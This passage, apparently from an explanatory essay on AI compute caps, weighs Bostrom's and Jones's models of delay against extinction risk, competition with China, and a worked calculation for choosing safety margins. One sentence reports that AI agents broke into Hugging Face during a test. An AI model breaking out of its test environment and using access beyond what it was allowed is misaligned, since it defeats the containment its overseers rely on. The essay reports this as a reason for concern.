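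Roughly 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from its first day, a year's delay would save more existing people than would die because of it if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. In the AI Futures Project's example, using the available delay lowers the risk by 35 points, which would easily justify it. If the risk were 1% and a year of research halved it, the reduction would be only 0.5 points, and more people would die because of the delay than it would save.

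Bostrom's preferred strategy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. His argument therefore counts more against a low cap on training than against a later limit on release. But in his models the catastrophe happens at launch, so a finished but unreleased system is harmless. MIRI wants to cap training because it thinks such a system might be impossible to contain. Agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which suggests that the worry is reasonable, although those agents were far from superintelligent.

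The calculations also consider only people alive today, as Bostrom acknowledges. In earlier work, he showed that even very long delays could be right if future generations count and waiting makes extinction less likely. Among people alive today, the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That description fits the paper's 97% calculation better than it fits the recommendation to pause before release. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic complained that it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to cite it as support for going faster anyway. One reply was that the interests of existing people can be part of a more complete view and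 are worth studying separately. Another was that voters and governments usually care about an even narrower group, since they give little weight to people in other countries.

### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

Someone who doubts that AI will defeat ageing might still want it to make people richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year. It is worth continuing until a year of life is worth

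10% ÷ 1% = 10

times a person's yearly consumption. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times consumption. It becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them.

How quickly the value of a year of life rises depends on how fast extra money loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, each doubling of consumption brings the same increase in well-being. The value of a year of life then reaches the limit of ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster (a risk aversion of 2), people should stop after 4.5 years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. Doubling the yearly risk to 2% lowers the limit from ten to five, which is below the current value of six, so people shouldn't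 start at all.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction when people adopt AI, and gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does, because well-being has an upper limit. Longer lives justify much more. Jones and Bostrom thus suggest that better medicine is the most valuable thing a cap could delay. A cap that leaves room for medical AI gives up less of that benefit, although some biological models are themselves dangerous.

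Jones, like Bostrom in his simplest model, compares using AI with never using it. He acknowledges that safety research might make waiting worthwhile, and that his model treats the certain death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Many people think extinction is worse. A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* argued that the model ignores the real case against extinction and so greatly overvalues risky choices.

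Jones tests what happens when the future counts for more. Without medical benefits, the acceptable risk falls towards zero. If AI halves the death rate, however, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. This result assumes there is no other way to get those longer lives. If waiting five years would bring the same medicine with much less danger, someone who cared about the distant future would wait.

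Developers may also accept more risk than society should, which is a reason not to let them choose their own margins. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

### Rivals and the case against slowing down

A cap may also delay the benefits without preventing the danger, if someone else goes ahead. Bostrom warns that a pause could move the work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its pledge to pause.

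This objection is more serious for larger margins. A sixfold margin delays progress by 8 to 13 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, so the United States could perhaps adopt a sixfold margin alone. A 60-fold margin delays progress by 18 to 31 months, which is longer than the American lead would last. Margins that large need an international agreement or some other way to slow China down.

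The Institute for Progress recommends extending the American lead in AI through stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of model weights, and measures to stop foreign companies from copying American models' abilities. It also wants policies to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. A voluntary cap would disadvantage the companies that adopt it. Applying the cap to every American company would remove that disadvantage among them, but the United States would still be at a disadvantage to countries without a cap.

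Other people doubt that slowing down is needed at all. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that fully automated AI research might only continue the present trend, for example because developers run short of data. A cap meant to prevent an explosion in capability would then have delayed useful models unnecessarily. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose work Gan discusses, show that faster progress can reduce total risk if standing still is also dangerous. For example, a world with AI that can design pathogens but not vaccines might be safer if it quickly developed more capable models. Their argument is strongest when the next models would mainly help defenders, which nobody can be sure of in advance.

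The cost also depends on what developers do with the compute that a cap frees. The Institute for Progress argues that innovation as a whole need not slow down if developers put that compute to other uses. Gan's formula supports this in the short term. If customers received 95% of compute instead of 45%, the value of their services would rise by about 45% (√(95 ÷ 45) − 1), even with no improvement in the models. Development at full speed would eventually have given them more than that through better models, so the argument works best for a temporary cap.

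### A cap set too low or too high

A cap set too low delays useful models, and one set too high allows the harm it was supposed to prevent. Nobody can avoid both errors. MIRI compares the choice to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard. But delay could also harm people who would benefit from the models, just as stopping could harm a patient being driven to hospital.

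A small calculation can weigh the two errors. Take the earlier developer whose typical errors multiplied to 15 and whose margin factor of 60 failed 1 time in 20. At fifteenfold growth, each doubling of the margin costs about three more months. Measure every cost in months of delay, and suppose that a cap set too high leads to one of two harms. A repairable harm, such as a wave of account thefts that ends when the company withdraws the model, is as bad as 15 months of delay. A permanent harm is as bad as 1,000 months. (These figures are invented.) The expected cost is

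extra delay + chance the cap is too high × harm

| Margin factor | Extra delay (months) | Chance the cap is too high | Expected cost if harm is repairable | Expected cost if harm is permanent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0 | 50% | 7.5 | 500 |
| 30 | 3 | 20.5% | 6.1 | 208 |
| 60 | 6 | 5% | 6.8 | 56 |
| 120 | 9 | 0.7% | 9.1 | 16 |
| 240 | 12 | 0.05% | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| 480 | 15 | 0.002% | 15.0 | 15.0 |

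The best margin factor in the table is 30 for the repairable harm and 240 for the permanent one. The larger margin adds only nine months of delay, even though the permanent harm is 67 times as bad, because each doubling of the margin makes failure much less likely.

That assumes the errors are independent. If they all rise and fall together, a factor of 240 fails 1 time in 20, and each doubling adds less protection. The best factor then rises to about 1,900 for the permanent harm but falls to 15 for the repairable harm, where a wider margin no longer prevents enough harm to be worth the wait. Greater uncertainty therefore justifies a wider margin only if the harm is bad enough.

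Bostrom's figures give a rough check on the 1,000 months. At 170,000 deaths a day, it would take about 1,500 months of delay for as many people to die as are alive today. So if passing the critical level would certainly kill everyone, even someone who counts only existing people and attributes every death to the delay should choose a factor of about 240. If the chance of that were only 1%, the expected harm would be equivalent to about 15 months of delay, and the best factor would again be 30. Someone who also counts future generations would choose a wider margin in both cases.

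A regulator can usually correct a cap that is too low by raising it, which limits the loss from excessive caution. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause might become a permanent ban, which would make the low cap an error nobody could undo. A fixed review date makes this outcome less likely.

The same company may need several margins. If it offers a model only through its own servers and can detect misuse within days, it can accept a narrow margin for dangers such as fraud. It needs a much wider one before it publishes the weights, or before it lets anyone use a model that might help design a pathogen.
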